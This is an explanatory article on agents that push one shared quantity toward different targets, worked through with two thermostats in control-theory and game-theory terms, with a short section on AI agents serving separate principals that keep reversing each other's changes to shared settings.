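# When AI agents pursue conflicting targets for one quantity: deadlocks and equilibria that none of them wants

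## What does it mean for agents to pursue conflicting targets for one quantity?

Agents pursue conflicting targets for one quantity when each can change the same variable and each tries to move it to a different value. An agent here is anything that measures some part of the world and acts to change it, such as a thermostat, a pricing program, a person, or an AI system that edits files and runs commands for someone. Control engineers, game theorists and computer scientists all study parts of this problem under different names. A room with two thermostats illustrates most of those parts.

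Suppose one thermostat controls a cooler and is set to 20 degrees, while another controls a heater in the same room and is set to 24. It is 22 degrees both indoors and outdoors. The room is two degrees above the cooler's setting and two degrees below the heater's, so both machines run. They run all afternoon without changing the temperature, and the only lasting sign of the conflict is a higher electricity bill.

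The temperature is the *shared quantity*, the one variable that both agents can change. The numbers on the dials are their *targets*, which control engineers call setpoints. Each thermostat works by *feedback*, repeatedly measuring the temperature and acting on the gap between the measurement and its target. Its *effort* is how strongly it pushes the temperature, and in which direction. Suppose each machine delivers half a kilowatt of heating or cooling for every degree between the temperature and its target. At 22 degrees, the heater adds one kilowatt and the cooler removes one. *Opposed effort* is the part of the agents' effort that cancels out, as all of it does here, and so leaves the shared quantity unchanged. If the heater added three kilowatts and the cooler removed two, two kilowatts on each side would be opposed effort, and the remaining one would warm the room. An agent whose effort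 has reached its limit is in *saturation*. Each agent acts on behalf of a *principal*, which is a person or organisation. The principals here are two occupants, who may never have spoken about the temperature.

Agents with different targets conflict only when the value that satisfies one counts as an error for the other. A heater with a target of 20 degrees and a cooler with a target of 24 don't conflict, because at 22 degrees neither has an error to correct and neither runs. William Powers, whose 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* modelled people as stacks of feedback systems, defined conflict in terms of error. In a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013), he wrote, "For one system to correct its error, the other system must experience error." His example was two people who arrive at opposite sides of a swinging door. Two rocks rolling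 against each other would simply stop, but each person finds the door moving the wrong way and pushes harder.

Agents can have conflicting targets even when their settings match. A thermostat set to 22 degrees whose sensor reads two degrees low will bring the room to 24, so its effective target is 24, which conflicts with that of an accurate thermostat also set to 22.

### Stability and preference

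LibreTexts' *Notions of Stability*, a page of engineering course notes, defines an *equilibrium* as a state in which a system stays forever if it starts there. The room at 22 degrees is in equilibrium, since the heating and cooling cancel and no heat flows through the walls. *Stability* concerns what happens after a small disturbance. Suppose a meeting fills the room and warms it to 23. The cooler's output rises to one and a half kilowatts, the heater's falls to half a kilowatt, and the room returns to 22 after the people leave. LibreTexts calls an equilibrium asymptotically stable if a system that starts near enough to it stays near it and returns to it in the long run. The room with two thermostats meets both conditions. Together, the thermostats resist the disturbance more strongly than either would alone, because both respond to it.

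Those conditions concern only distance and time, not what anyone wants, so a stable state isn't necessarily a good one. This room is stable at a temperature that neither occupant chose and at a running cost that both would prefer to avoid.

Game theory has its own notion of equilibrium, which depends on what people want. The field studies how the choices of rational players combine into outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that no player may have intended those outcomes. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. If the two occupants can only leave their machines on or switch them off, and both care more about the temperature than about the bill, leaving both machines on is a Nash equilibrium. If the occupant who likes 24 degrees switches off her heater, the cooler pulls the room below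 22, further from what she wants, so she leaves it on. Her neighbour leaves the cooler on for the same reason.

If both machines switched off, the room would stay at 22 and the bill would fall to zero. This would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. A Nash equilibrium rules out only the gains that an agent can make by acting alone, so agents may indefinitely miss gains that require two of them to act at once.

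A physical equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. The room settles at 22 without anybody reasoning about it. One occupant might care more about the bill than the temperature if she read it. In that case the temperature is stable, but the occupants aren't in a Nash equilibrium, because she could gain by switching off on her own. A standoff like this ends when somebody notices it, but one that is also a Nash equilibrium can continue after that.

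### How such a conflict can end

The room stays at 22 degrees because the agents are pushing against each other. The shared quantity settles between their targets, at a point that depends on how hard each agent pushes per degree of error, and the agents have to keep pushing to hold it there. A visitor with a thermometer would think the room had a single thermostat set to 22.

Many controllers, however, keep increasing their effort for as long as any error remains, a rule that engineers call *integral action*. Two thermostats of this type cannot settle at a compromise of 22 degrees, because both would still have an error. Each raises its output until it reaches its maximum. If the machines are equally powerful, heating and cooling cancel again, this time at full power, and the room stays at the temperature it would have had with both machines off. This is a *deadlock* in the broad sense, a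 standstill in which agents keep pushing, or cannot move at all, and none reaches its target.

When two agents differ in strength, the stronger one can reach its target. Suppose the heater can deliver up to three kilowatts and the cooler only two. The cooler reaches its limit first. The heater uses two kilowatts to cancel it and, if the third is enough to replace the heat that leaks outdoors, holds the room at exactly 24. The occupant who likes 24 gets it, but her heater uses two kilowatts more than it would without her neighbour's cooler, which runs at full power and doesn't change the temperature. The outcome depends on capacity and not on the importance of each target, so it would be the same if the cooler were protecting a store of medicines.

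Delays in measuring or acting can turn a conflict into *oscillation*, in which the quantity keeps moving as each agent prevails in turn. ENERGY STAR's *Make Humidification Adjustments*, a guidance page from the US government's energy-efficiency programme, describes a case from data centres known in the trade as "CRAC fighting", after the computer room air conditioners. One unit measures too much humidity, chills the air to dry it, then reheats the air. A nearby unit then measures too little humidity and adds steam, which warms the room, so it has to cool the air again. By then the first unit measures too much humidity, and the cycle repeats. Powers's followers found the same pattern within individual people. *Introduction to Modern Psychology*, a textbook based on his theory, describes a woman who wanted to be thin and also wanted to be her own boss. She asked friends to remind her when she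 overate, felt dominated when they did, and ate in defiance. Her weight went up and down as she acted on one aim and then the other.

*Livelock* is continual activity without progress. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, gives the example of two warehouse machines that repeatedly head for the same shelf, detect a possible collision, and both back away. Müller counts any oscillation that impedes progress as a livelock, but not every livelock is an oscillation, since agents can also keep dodging each other in new ways without returning to an earlier position.

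Conflicts over software settings probably end in livelock. A room can settle at 22 even if no agent aims for 22, but a configuration file contains whatever the last edit put there. If one agent writes 20 and another writes 24, the first finds the wrong value and writes 20 again. Effort here is how many edits an agent makes and how drastic they are, and opposed effort is the edits that undo each other. The exchange stops with a winner if one agent gives up or gains the means to lock the other out.

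### Two problems that look similar

Two occupants who both want 24 degrees can also cause a problem if each plugs in an extra heater and together they blow the fuse. This is overuse of a shared resource, as in overgrazing and overfishing, where every agent wants more of the same thing and their combined efforts do the harm. When targets conflict, the harm comes instead from efforts that cancel each other out. Overuse shows in the quantity itself, as the fish stock shrinks or the circuit overloads, but a conflict over targets can leave the quantity steady and show only in how much effort the agents use. The remedies differ as well. A quota can cure overuse completely, whereas capping the power of two thermostats with conflicting targets reduces the energy they waste but doesn't settle whether the room should be at 20 degrees, 24 or somewhere between.

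The other neighbouring problem is deadlock in the computer scientist's narrower sense. Müller defines it as a state in which a set of processes waits endlessly for resources that other processes in the same state are occupying. A 1971 paper by Coffman and colleagues gave four conditions, all of them necessary:

- each task claims exclusive control of the resources it needs;
- it keeps what it has while it waits for more;
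- nobody can take a resource away from a task by force;
- the waiting forms a closed circle, each task holding something that the next one needs.

In a simple case, one program has locked file A and needs file B, while another has locked B and needs A. Müller studies warehouses, where driverless vehicles on a track can each occupy the stretch another must enter next.

The thermostats do not fit this description. Neither has exclusive control of the temperature, and neither is waiting. The heater and the cooler may be running at full power, while the locked programs sit idle. More importantly, the two programs have compatible goals, since both can finish if one releases its file and lets the other go first. The thermostats' targets are incompatible because a room cannot stay at both 20 and 24 degrees, whatever order the thermostats act in. A lock is therefore a poor solution to a conflict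 over targets. It would stop the heater and the cooler from running together, but it would let whichever thermostat obtained the lock set the temperature.

### Why AI agents that work as intended can meet the problem

In a building, one designer can be responsible for both heating and cooling, and a code can enforce that responsibility. According to National Research Council Canada, one energy code requirement is meant to limit the probability that controls will call for simultaneous heating and cooling of a space. AI agents that work for separate principals may have no common designer. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, reports that agents are taking on more tasks in shared codebases and markets, and warns that present institutions assume that human-speed oversight is sufficient.

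Suppose a finance department instructs one agent to keep a company's computing bill under a ceiling, and a customer-support team instructs another to keep the website fast. The budget allows ten servers, but the speed goal needs fourteen. Both agents have permission to change the number of servers, so one lowers it and the other raises it. Neither instruction mentions servers, and neither principal knows it has set a target for them. Each agent does what its principal asked and would pass any test that the principal ran on it alone. The fault appears only when the two agents run together, and nobody tested them that way.

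Conflicting targets are harder to resolve when the agents do not know about each other. An agent that finds its change reversed may attribute this to a failed save, a restart or a bug, and in each case the sensible response is to make the change again. New Savanna illustrates the difficulty with a children's game in which Harry, blindfolded, searches for a ball while other players call out "warmer" or "colder". John is guiding him to a red ball and Frank to a green one on the opposite side of the room. Harry can reach a ball by following one voice, but if he cannot tell the voices apart, he hears "warmer" and "colder" at once and may reach neither. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists *information asymmetries*, where some agents know things that others do not, as a risk factor, and treats miscoordination, conflict and collusion as separate failure modes. Two agents that are unaware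 of each other have both conflicting targets and a failure to coordinate, since they cannot bargain over a disagreement that neither has detected.

Agents that disagree can override each other when they share write access, meaning that they all have permission to change the same thing. If only the finance agent could change the number of servers, the support agent would have to request more, and a person could read the request. When both agents can change it, the disagreement appears as a number that keeps changing. Data centres have had a similar problem. ENERGY STAR's *Use Sensors and Controls* recommends central control of cooling units partly because, without it, one unit may add humidity to a room while another removes it.

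Greater skill does not by itself protect agents from this conflict. Powers thought that better control systems would have more violent and disabling conflicts, and the thermostat example supports this. A heater can easily overpower a weak, sluggish cooler, but not a strong, precise one. However, Powers was writing about brains, and the comparison with AI agents is limited. A thermostat cannot discover the other thermostat, whereas a language-model agent can read the edit history, see that another account made the changes, and write to that account's owner. Anthropic has tested whether agents actually do this by instructing three agents to rewrite one program, each in a different language.

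## What happens when two feedback controllers hold one variable to different setpoints?

Two thermostats with different setpoints work against each other until their efforts balance or one machine reaches its maximum output. The outcome is therefore easy to calculate, and it depends mostly on how each controller turns an error into effort and how much effort it can deliver.

The room from the previous section will do for the calculation, with rounder numbers. Call its temperature q. It rests at 22 degrees when both machines are off, and the targets are again 20 for the cooler and 24 for the heater. One unit of effort is whatever changes the temperature by one degree. The cooler's effort, u₁, counts as negative and the heater's, u₂, as positive, so the temperature is

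q = 22 + u₁ + u₂

This leaves out the time that heat takes to spread through a room, which matters further on.

### Proportional control

The simplest controller multiplies its error by a fixed number, the *gain*. Its effort is u = k(r − q), where r is the target and k the gain. Give both machines a gain of 10. At 22 degrees the cooler's error is −2 and its effort −20, while the heater's error is +2 and its effort +20. The efforts add up to zero, so the room stays at 22. With gains of 100 the errors are the same, the efforts are −200 and +200, and the room still stays at 22. (No household machine could cool a room by 200 degrees. Limits on effort come in below.)

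With a gain of 10, the heater alone would bring the room to 23.8 degrees with an effort of 1.8. It would stop slightly short of 24 because a proportional controller produces effort only when there is some error. Adding the cooler raises the heater's effort elevenfold and leaves the room further from the heater's target. At a gain of 100, the heater alone would reach 23.98 degrees, and adding the cooler would multiply its effort by 101. When both gains equal k and the resting temperature is midway between the targets, the factor is 1 + k.

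This quantifies William Powers's claim that better control systems have worse conflicts. In the passage that New Savanna reproduces, Powers also called conflict the most serious malfunction of the brain short of physical damage. He thought it removed control systems from action "as effectively as if they had been cut out with a knife", while their bad influence on the rest of the brain remained. That is too strong for proportional controllers, which keep some of their influence. If the heater's owner turns her dial up by one degree, the room warms by 0.48 degrees, about half the 0.91 degrees it would warm without the cooler.

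Substituting both control rules into the equation for the room gives the general result. Write q₀ for the resting temperature and d for any outside disturbance, such as a draught. Then q = q₀ + d + k₁(r₁ − q) + k₂(r₂ − q), and collecting the terms in q gives

q = (q₀ + d + k₁r₁ + k₂r₂) / (1 + k₁ + k₂)

Without a disturbance, the room settles at an average of the resting temperature, with a weight of 1, and the two targets, each weighted by its controller's gain. If the heater's gain rises to 30 while the cooler's stays at 10, the room settles at 22.98 degrees. Three coolers with a gain of 10 each have the same effect as one with a gain of 30. Against one heater with a gain of 10, they would hold the room at 21.02 degrees.

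The disturbance d is divided by the same denominator. The standoff's one real benefit is therefore that two machines hold the temperature steadier than one would. Suppose a draught from an open window would cool an unheated room by 10 degrees. With both machines running at a gain of 10, the temperature falls by 10/21, or 0.48 degrees. With the heater alone, it would fall by 10/11, or 0.91 degrees. When both run, the heater's effort rises from 20 to 24.8 and the cooler's falls from 20 to 15.2, and both changes warm the room.

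### A controller that nobody built

Powers's followers noticed this steadiness and built a theory of groups on it. Their field, *perceptual control theory*, holds that people and animals vary their behaviour to keep what they perceive close to internal targets. Kent McClelland, a sociologist who taught at Grinnell College, extended the theory to people who act on the same part of the world. His faculty page, *Kent McClelland*, describes his recent work as a study of how social structures emerge from "the collective control of perception". It lists a 2004 paper on the subject, subtitled *Constructing Order from Conflict*.

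Martin Taylor's *PPC Vol 3* (2023) describes a demonstration that McClelland gave at a 1993 meeting of the Control Systems Group. Two simulated controllers acted on one variable and had different targets for it. An observer who pushed the variable and watched it return would have concluded that a single controller was at work. This apparent controller, which Taylor calls a "Giant Virtual Controller", had a gain equal to the sum of the two real gains. Its target lay between the two real targets, at a point that depended on the gains.

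The weighted average confirms this. A single controller with a gain of 20 and a target of 22 would hold the room at 22 + d/21, the same temperature that the cooler and heater produce together. The only difference is that in still air the single controller would use no effort, while the cooler and heater each use 20 units.

Taylor extends the result to large groups whose members act occasionally rather than continuously. In his thought experiment, players stand around a slippery table and slide pebbles at a puck, each trying to knock it towards a spot they have chosen. They throw less often as the puck nears that spot. A game manager tells some players to aim for one place and the rest to aim for another, and neither team knows about the other's instructions. The puck ends up jittering around the average of all the players' spots, which may be far from any one of them. If a newcomer moves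 the puck, the pebbles bring it back. Each player sees only that the puck hardly moves however hard they hit it, and can't tell from this that a conflict is the cause. The players are more like software agents making separate edits than the thermostats are, although a puck can rest between two spots, while many settings have no value in between.

*PPC Vol 3* describes a further complication when agents measure slightly different things. Suppose two agents view the same object from different angles, and one controls x + y while the other controls 1.2x + 0.8y. An outsider who disturbs the object may conclude that something is controlling 1.1x + 0.9y, a combination that neither agent measures.

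Perceptual control theorists disagree about whether to call this control. Marken (2021), in *Social Control*, writes that a variable in conflict can appear to be under control when it isn't. He calls such cases virtual controlled variables and wants researchers to distinguish them from variables that a group really controls. Taylor does call it control, but accepts that no individual in the conflict holds the virtual target, so the dispute is about what the word means. The room at 22 degrees is under control if that means resisting disturbances, but not if it means that some agent brings a quantity to that agent's own target. Marken's usage seems better for anyone who has to repair the system, because the virtual target can be changed only by changing one of the real targets or gains. Taylor's usage suits someone who just needs a steady temperature. The owner of a plant that does best at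 22 degrees can rely on the room without knowing why it is steady, at least while the machines have power to spare.

### Integral action and the limits of power

Many industrial controllers add integral action to remove the small lasting error that proportional control leaves. Suppose both machines now do this, with each degree of error changing a machine's effort by one unit per unit of time.

Both integral controllers start from zero effort at 22 degrees. The cooler's error is −2, so its effort falls by 2 per unit of time, while the heater's effort rises by 2. These changes cancel, so the temperature stays at 22 and the errors don't change. By time 10 the efforts are −20 and +20, the values at which the proportional controllers with a gain of 10 settled. The integral controllers' efforts keep moving apart, and by time 100 they would be −200 and +200 if the machines were powerful enough.

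Looking separately at the sum and the difference of the two efforts shows why. The sum drives the room's temperature, and feedback stabilizes it. Any departure from 22 degrees changes both efforts in the direction that corrects it, so the departure dies away twice as fast as it would with one controller. The difference, u₂ − u₁, grows at a constant rate of (24 − q) − (20 − q) = 4 per unit of time. Because the temperature q cancels out, feedback through the room cannot slow this growth.

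In practice, saturation stops the growth. Suppose the cooler can deliver at most 30 units of effort and the heater 50. The cooler reaches its limit at time 15. The heater's effort is also 30 at that moment but keeps rising, so the room begins to warm. The room reaches 23.3 degrees one time unit later and 23.9 after three, then settles at 24 with the heater's effort at 32. Of those 32 units, 30 cancel the cooler and two warm the room.

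McClelland's demonstration also used integral action and ended the same way. *PPC Vol 3* reports that the conflict escalated until one controller reached its maximum force, after which the other controlled the variable "as though the weaker one was not there". In the heater's case, the temperature is the same as it would be without the cooler, but the heater has less power in reserve. Without the cooler, it would need two of its 50 units and have 48 left for cold weather, but with the cooler at full power it has 18 left.

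In cold enough weather, even the smaller machine can hold the room at its own setpoint. The table shows the temperature at which the room settles for different amounts of cooling from the weather.

| Push from the weather | Cooler's effort | Heater's effort | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 (at limit) | +32 | 24 |
| −10 | −30 (at limit) | +42 | 24 |
| −20 | −30 (at limit) | +50 (at limit) | 22 |
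| −30 | −22 | +50 (at limit) | 20 |

In all four rows, the outcome depends on the temperature the room would reach with both machines at full power. If that temperature is above 24, the heater eases off and holds the room at 24. If it is below 20, the cooler eases off and holds the room at 20. If it is between the two targets, both machines keep running at full power and the room stays at that temperature, with neither machine controlling it. "The stronger agent wins" is therefore shorthand, because the outcome depends on the weather as well as the machines' power.

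When both limits are 30, the result is a deadlock at full power. Both machines reach their limits at time 15, and in still air a thermometer shows 22 degrees throughout. But a draught that would have cooled the room by only 0.07 degrees under the proportional pair now cools it by the full 1.5. Between 20 and 24 degrees, the temperature drifts with the weather while both machines stay at full power. Powers's image of the knife fits this case well, because two working controllers keep using power but no longer do anything useful.

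Recovery from this state can be slow. A plain integral controller keeps adding up its error after the machine it controls has reached its limit, a fault that engineers call *windup*. Suppose the standoff has lasted until time 75. The heater's controller has then built up a total of 150, although the heater can deliver only 30. If the weather now warms the room to 25 degrees, the heater should ease off at once, but the total falls by only one per unit of time. The heater therefore runs at full power for another 120 units, until the total drops below 30. Most industrial controllers include some protection against windup.

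With integral action, the effort the agents waste also stops depending on how much they disagree once they reach their limits. For proportional controllers, opposed effort is proportional to the gap between the targets, so two thermostats set to 21.8 and 22.2 waste a tenth as much as two set to 20 and 24. For integral controllers, the smaller gap only slows the escalation. The cooler reaches its limit of 30 at time 150 instead of time 15, and from then on the opposed effort is 30 in both cases.

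The temperature at which the room first settles is a poor guide to where it ends up, because the controllers' speeds set the temporary compromise, while the final result depends partly on their capacities. Suppose the cooler's integral action works at three times the heater's rate. The room quickly settles near 21 degrees, closer to the cooler's target, and stays there while both efforts grow by 3 per unit of time. Just before time 10, the cooler reaches its limit of 30. The heater, whose limit is 50, then raises the room to 24 degrees.

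Proportional controllers with high gains behave in nearly the same way when their power is limited. With gains of 100 and limits of 30 and 50, the cooler runs at full power and the heater brings the room to 23.7 degrees. The room settles at the compromise of 22 degrees only if the gains are low enough, or the machines powerful enough, for both controllers to stay within their limits.

### Drift in industrial controllers

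*Split parallel control* (Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad, 2025) analyses a process-control scheme in which two controllers with different setpoints act on one measured variable through separate valves. The paper, from the Swedish chemicals company Perstorp and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the scheme as common in industry but little studied in universities.

In their basic simulation the setpoints are 50 and 52, and both controllers combine proportional and integral action. The variable starts at 51 and stays there while one valve gradually closes and the other opens. At about time 80 the first valve is fully closed, and the remaining controller then brings the variable to 52. Their listed tuning implies that each valve drifts by about 0.17 percentage points per unit of time, or about 13 points while the variable stays at 51. They chose 51 as the starting value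 so that the variable would stay still, and from another start it would have moved first. The simulation still follows the same course as the worked example, in which the variable holds at a compromise value while a hidden escalation continues, until one controller reaches its limit and the other suddenly brings the variable to its own setpoint.

They call the hidden part *internal instability*. Their analysis describes each loop by a quantity L, which is the controller's response multiplied by the response of the process it acts on. With C₁ for the first controller's response, the effort of that controller is

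u₁ = C₁ / (1 + L₁ + L₂) × (r₁ + L₂(r₁ − r₂))

We can check this equation against the proportional example, where C and L both equal the gain of 10. Measured from the resting temperature of 22, the cooler's target is −2 and the heater's is +2, so r₁ − r₂ is −4. The effort is 10/21 × (−2 − 40), or −20, as before. With integral action, L₂ contains a term that accumulates over time, and the equation multiplies it by the gap between the setpoints. The effort therefore grows as long as the gap exists and nothing limits it, and a wider gap makes it grow faster. The corresponding equation for the measured variable has no such term, so the variable can stay steady at 51 while the valve positions move further apart.

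Equal setpoints make that last term vanish, but some trouble can remain. *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition*, a control engineering textbook, simulates two motors that turn the same shaft under identical proportional-integral controllers with the same target speed. The motors share the load until a brief measurement error affects one controller. The shaft then returns to the right speed, but the first motor now carries much more of the load and the second is braking.

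The same thing can happen in the room with both thermostats set to 22 degrees. Suppose the heater's sensor reads three degrees low for five units of time and then recovers. The difference between the efforts grows by 3 × 5, or 15, and does not shrink afterwards. The room returns to 22 degrees with the heater at +7.5 and the cooler at −7.5. Neither controller measures an error, so neither changes its output. According to the textbook, the difference between the motors' efforts is neither observable nor controllable, because it can't be inferred from the shaft's speed or changed by correcting that speed. Agents can therefore keep working against each other after the disagreement that caused it has ended, or start doing so even though their principals have always agreed. The problem does not occur with purely proportional control, because the ratio of the gains determines how the motors share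 the load. The textbook's solution is to allow only one integrator in the whole system.

### Oscillation

Internal instability leaves the measured variable calm, but delays can make that variable swing. At a certain frequency, the correction arrives half a cycle late, so it adds to the swing it should remove. The swings die away if the loop feeds back less than the whole of each swing, and grow if it feeds back more. The *gain margin* is the factor by which an engineer could raise a loop's gain before the swings stopped dying away. A loop with a gain margin of 2 feeds back half of each swing.

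When two loops with similar delays are active together, their gains add up. This helps them resist a draught, which is the standoff's one benefit, but it can also make them unstable because their corrections arrive late. Forsman and colleagues show that the pair is stable only if 1/GM₁ + 1/GM₂ is less than 1, where GM is each loop's gain margin when it runs alone. If the two margins are equal, each must be above 2. Two controllers with margins of 1.8 would each pass a test alone but oscillate together, since 1/1.8 + 1/1.8 is 1.11.

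The calm simulation was far from this boundary, since its tuning gives a gain margin of about 9.5. Later simulations used a much more aggressive tuning, with a margin of 1.31, and three different gaps between the setpoints. With setpoints of 50 and 52, and with 50 and 51.95, the variable oscillated at first and then settled after one valve reached its limit, because the remaining loop was stable alone. With setpoints of 50 and 51, the variable went into a *limit cycle*, an oscillation that repeats indefinitely at a constant size.

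So the smallest disagreement had the worst result. A plausible reason is that the losing controller stays inactive only while the variable remains well on the far side of its setpoint. When the winning controller holds the variable at 52, it has to dip by two to reach the loser's setpoint of 50, but at 51 a dip of one is enough. Each time the losing controller becomes active again, the swings resume. The result comes from one simulated process with a tuning that the authors call aggressive, and they doubt that the problem matters in practice with sensible settings. They recommend a gain margin of at least 2 for each loop. This is easy to arrange when one engineer tunes both controllers, but someone who tunes a controller without knowing that another exists might see no reason to leave such a margin.

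There is also no general proof of where such a system ends up. Forsman and colleagues conjecture that the final steady state depends only on the disturbances, the setpoints and the valve limits, not on the system's starting state. This is easy to confirm in the worked example. The room cannot be at 20 and 24 degrees at once, so at any resting point at least one machine must be at its limit, and the rule based on full power then leaves only one possible temperature. Real processes have delays and switch between controllers as valves open and close, and Forsman and colleagues say this switching makes stability hard to analyse. The conjecture also requires the setpoints to differ. The two motors had the same setpoint, and their final efforts depended on a past measurement error.

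### Standoffs that engineers build on purpose

Practitioners say the controllers are "fighting" each other before saturation, but they install this arrangement deliberately. A house with two sources of heat shows why. Cheap hot water has a setpoint of 23 degrees, and expensive electric heating has a setpoint of 22. On a mild day, the hot water holds the house at 23, which is above the electric controller's setpoint, so that controller turns its heater down to zero. On a very cold day, the hot water reaches 100 per cent and the temperature falls. As it nears 22 degrees, the electric heating starts and holds it there. The house always uses the cheaper source first, and the two controllers need no connection to each other.

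This works because the internal instability drives one controller's output to a limit, so only the other controller is active except during short transitions. Forsman and colleagues therefore count the instability as an advantage.

The house wastes no energy because the losing controller, an electric heater, cannot cool. The most it can do against the hot water is switch off. In the worked example, the losing controller is a cooler, so its limit is full power against the heater. If a second heater replaces that cooler, with the same target of 20 degrees and an output between 0 and 50 units, the first heater brings the room to 24 with an effort of 2 and the second stays off. If severe weather pushes the room down by 60 degrees, the first heater runs at its limit of 50, the second adds 8, and the room stays at 20. The targets still differ, but the heaters do not work against each other when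 the room settles.

A steam network uses the same idea for safety. One controller holds the pressure at 50 bar by sending steam through a turbine. A second controller, with a setpoint of 54 bar, operates a valve that vents steam to the air. Venting wastes steam, so the operators want the valve closed nearly all the time. It opens only if the turbine can't take enough steam and the pressure climbs to 54 bar.

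Forsman and colleagues' third application is a chain of storage tanks, each with a high and a low setpoint for its level. The slowest step in a plant, the bottleneck, limits the whole plant's output and can change from day to day. The paired controllers, together with selectors that pass on the lowest of several flow commands, automatically reconfigure around the current bottleneck. The gap between the setpoints is itself useful here because it lets the tanks fill or empty, which keeps production going for a while when a new bottleneck appears.

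The usual alternative is *split-range control*, in which a single controller works both valves in a fixed sequence. It can hold one setpoint throughout, whereas the parallel scheme must let the variable move from one setpoint to the other before it switches valves. But the parallel scheme lets each valve be tuned separately and lets an operator run either valve alone. It also does not react to brief disturbances. In one of the paper's simulations, a small disturbance did not activate the second controller, while a large one activated it briefly, which sped up the recovery. If a plant needs a single final value, a master controller can adjust both setpoints.

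All of these standoffs have one designer, who decided which controller should act first and chose the gap between the setpoints to suit.

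## Why would rational agents settle on an outcome that is bad for all of them?

Each agent can lower its own cost by pushing, and it ignores the part of the damage that falls on the other agent. The thermostats of the last section could not show this, because they followed fixed rules and chose nothing. Suppose instead that the owners of the heater and the cooler can set any effort they like, and that each wants to keep a personal cost as low as possible. A simple and common form for that cost is

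cost = (q − r)² + c × u²

Here q, r and u are the temperature, target and effort, as before, and c is the weight on effort. Squaring the error makes a two-degree miss four times as bad as a one-degree miss. The room still follows q = 22 + u₁ + u₂, and the targets are still 20 and 24.

To find the heater's best effort, hold the cooler's effort fixed and vary u₂. The cost changes at the rate 2(q − 24) + 2cu₂, and it is lowest where that rate is zero, which gives

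u₂ = (24 − q) / c

This is the rule of a proportional controller with a gain of 1/c. The cooler's rule is the same with 20 in place of 24. With c = 0.1 both gains are 10, so the Nash equilibrium is the standoff calculated earlier, with efforts of −20 and +20 and the room at 22 degrees. Each owner's loss is 4 for being two degrees from the target plus 0.1 × 400 = 40 for effort, or 44 in total. If both machines were off, the temperature would be the same and each owner's loss would be 4.

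### Why neither stops alone

Both machines are off at first. If the cooler stays off, the best effort for the heater's owner is 1.8, which warms the room to 23.8 degrees and cuts her cost from 4 to about 0.36. Her neighbour's cost rises from 4 to 14.6, so he has a strong reason to start the cooler.

When one machine pushes with s units, the other owner's best effort is (2 + s)/1.1, which is greater than s as long as s is below 20. Each owner therefore responds to the other by pushing harder. At 20 units, the best response is also 20, so neither owner wants to change.

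By then, stopping alone looks much worse than continuing. If the heater's owner switched it off while the cooler kept running at 20, the room would fall to 2 degrees and her loss would rise from 44 to 484.

The game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by confessing but both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. It differs in that the best effort here depends on the opponent's effort, whereas confessing is best whatever the other suspect does. Most of the 20 units of effort are a response to the other machine, and only 1.8 come from the goal of a warmer room.

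### Cheap effort

When the room rests midway between the targets, each owner's error is half the gap between them. Call it h. Each effort is h/c, so the equilibrium cost per owner is h² + c(h/c)², or

h² × (1 + 1/c)

With h = 2 and c = 0.1, this is 4 × 11 = 44. The loss increases with the square of the disagreement and with a smaller penalty on effort.

| Price of effort, c | Effort of each machine | Cost to each owner | Cost to an owner with no opponent |
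|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 44 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 404 | 0.04 |

When the price of effort falls to a tenth of its former level, each machine pushes ten times as hard. The squared effort rises a hundredfold, so the bill rises tenfold even at the lower price. A lower price therefore helps an agent working alone but hurts two agents with different targets. A tax that doubled the price from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut each owner's cost from 44 to 24, even if the owners got none of the revenue back.

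This result holds only while the agents can still push harder. If each machine is limited to 30 units, the cost per owner peaks at 64, when c is about 0.067 and both machines have just reached the limit. With c = 0.01, both machines still run at the limit, but each owner pays only 13.

The result also depends on squaring the effort term. Suppose instead that each unit of effort adds a fixed amount p to an owner's loss. At 22 degrees, more effort reduces an owner's squared error at a rate of 4 per unit. If p is above 4, leaving both machines off is an equilibrium. If p is below 4, each owner always gains by adding more effort, and both machines go to their limits, much as the integral controllers did. With a limit of 30, each owner's total loss is then 94 if p is 3 and 34 if p is 1. Lowering p below 4 therefore starts the conflict, but lowering it further reduces the loss. A fixed p is probably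 the better model for software agents, since the hundredth edit to a file takes about as much work as the first.

### Unequal costs

If the two owners pay different prices for effort, the equilibrium is the weighted average from the last section with gains of 1/c₁ and 1/c₂. The agent with the lower price has the larger weight, so the result is closer to its target. If the heater's price is halved to 0.05 and the cooler's stays at 0.1, the room settles at 22.65 degrees. The heater's owner then pays 38.5, which is 5.5 less than before, and her neighbour pays 77, which is 33 more.

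In this model, he would be worse off if his price of effort also fell to 0.05. The room would return to 22 degrees and both owners would pay 84, which is 7 more than he pays by staying behind. He would spend much more to move the temperature slightly, because the heater's owner matches about 95 per cent of any extra cooling. Cheaper effort lowers an agent's own cost only if the agent is ahead of its opponent or nearly level with it.

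### A single equilibrium

Some games have several equilibria, and players stuck in a bad one can agree to move to a better one. Drivers who keep to different sides of the road can agree on a side, and afterwards nobody wants to switch. The two owners don't have this option, because their game has only one equilibrium.

Gentil and Bhaya (2026), in *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*, prove the same result for a much larger class of games. A Friedkin–Johnsen network models how opinions spread. Each member repeatedly averages the opinions of others while keeping some attachment to an initial view. Outside players, such as rival campaigns, try to influence the opinions. Each player has a goal for every member's opinion and tries to minimize the squared distance from those goals plus a weight times the square of its own effort. With one member and two players who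 influence that member equally, this sum is the same as the one used for the room.

Gentil and Bhaya show that this is an *exact potential game*. One function, the potential, covers all the players, and whenever a single player changes its effort, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. For the room, the potential is

(u₁ + u₂)² + 0.1(u₁² + u₂²) + 4u₁ − 4u₂

Each owner's selfish adjustments lower this function, as if the two were working together to minimise it. The difficulty is that it differs from their total cost, which is

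2(u₁ + u₂)² + 0.1(u₁² + u₂²) + 8

The total cost lacks the potential's terms 4u₁ and −4u₂ because the pull towards 20 and the pull towards 24 cancel when the agents' costs are added. Moving from no effort to efforts of −20 and +20 lowers the potential from 0 to −80 but raises the total cost from 8 to 88.

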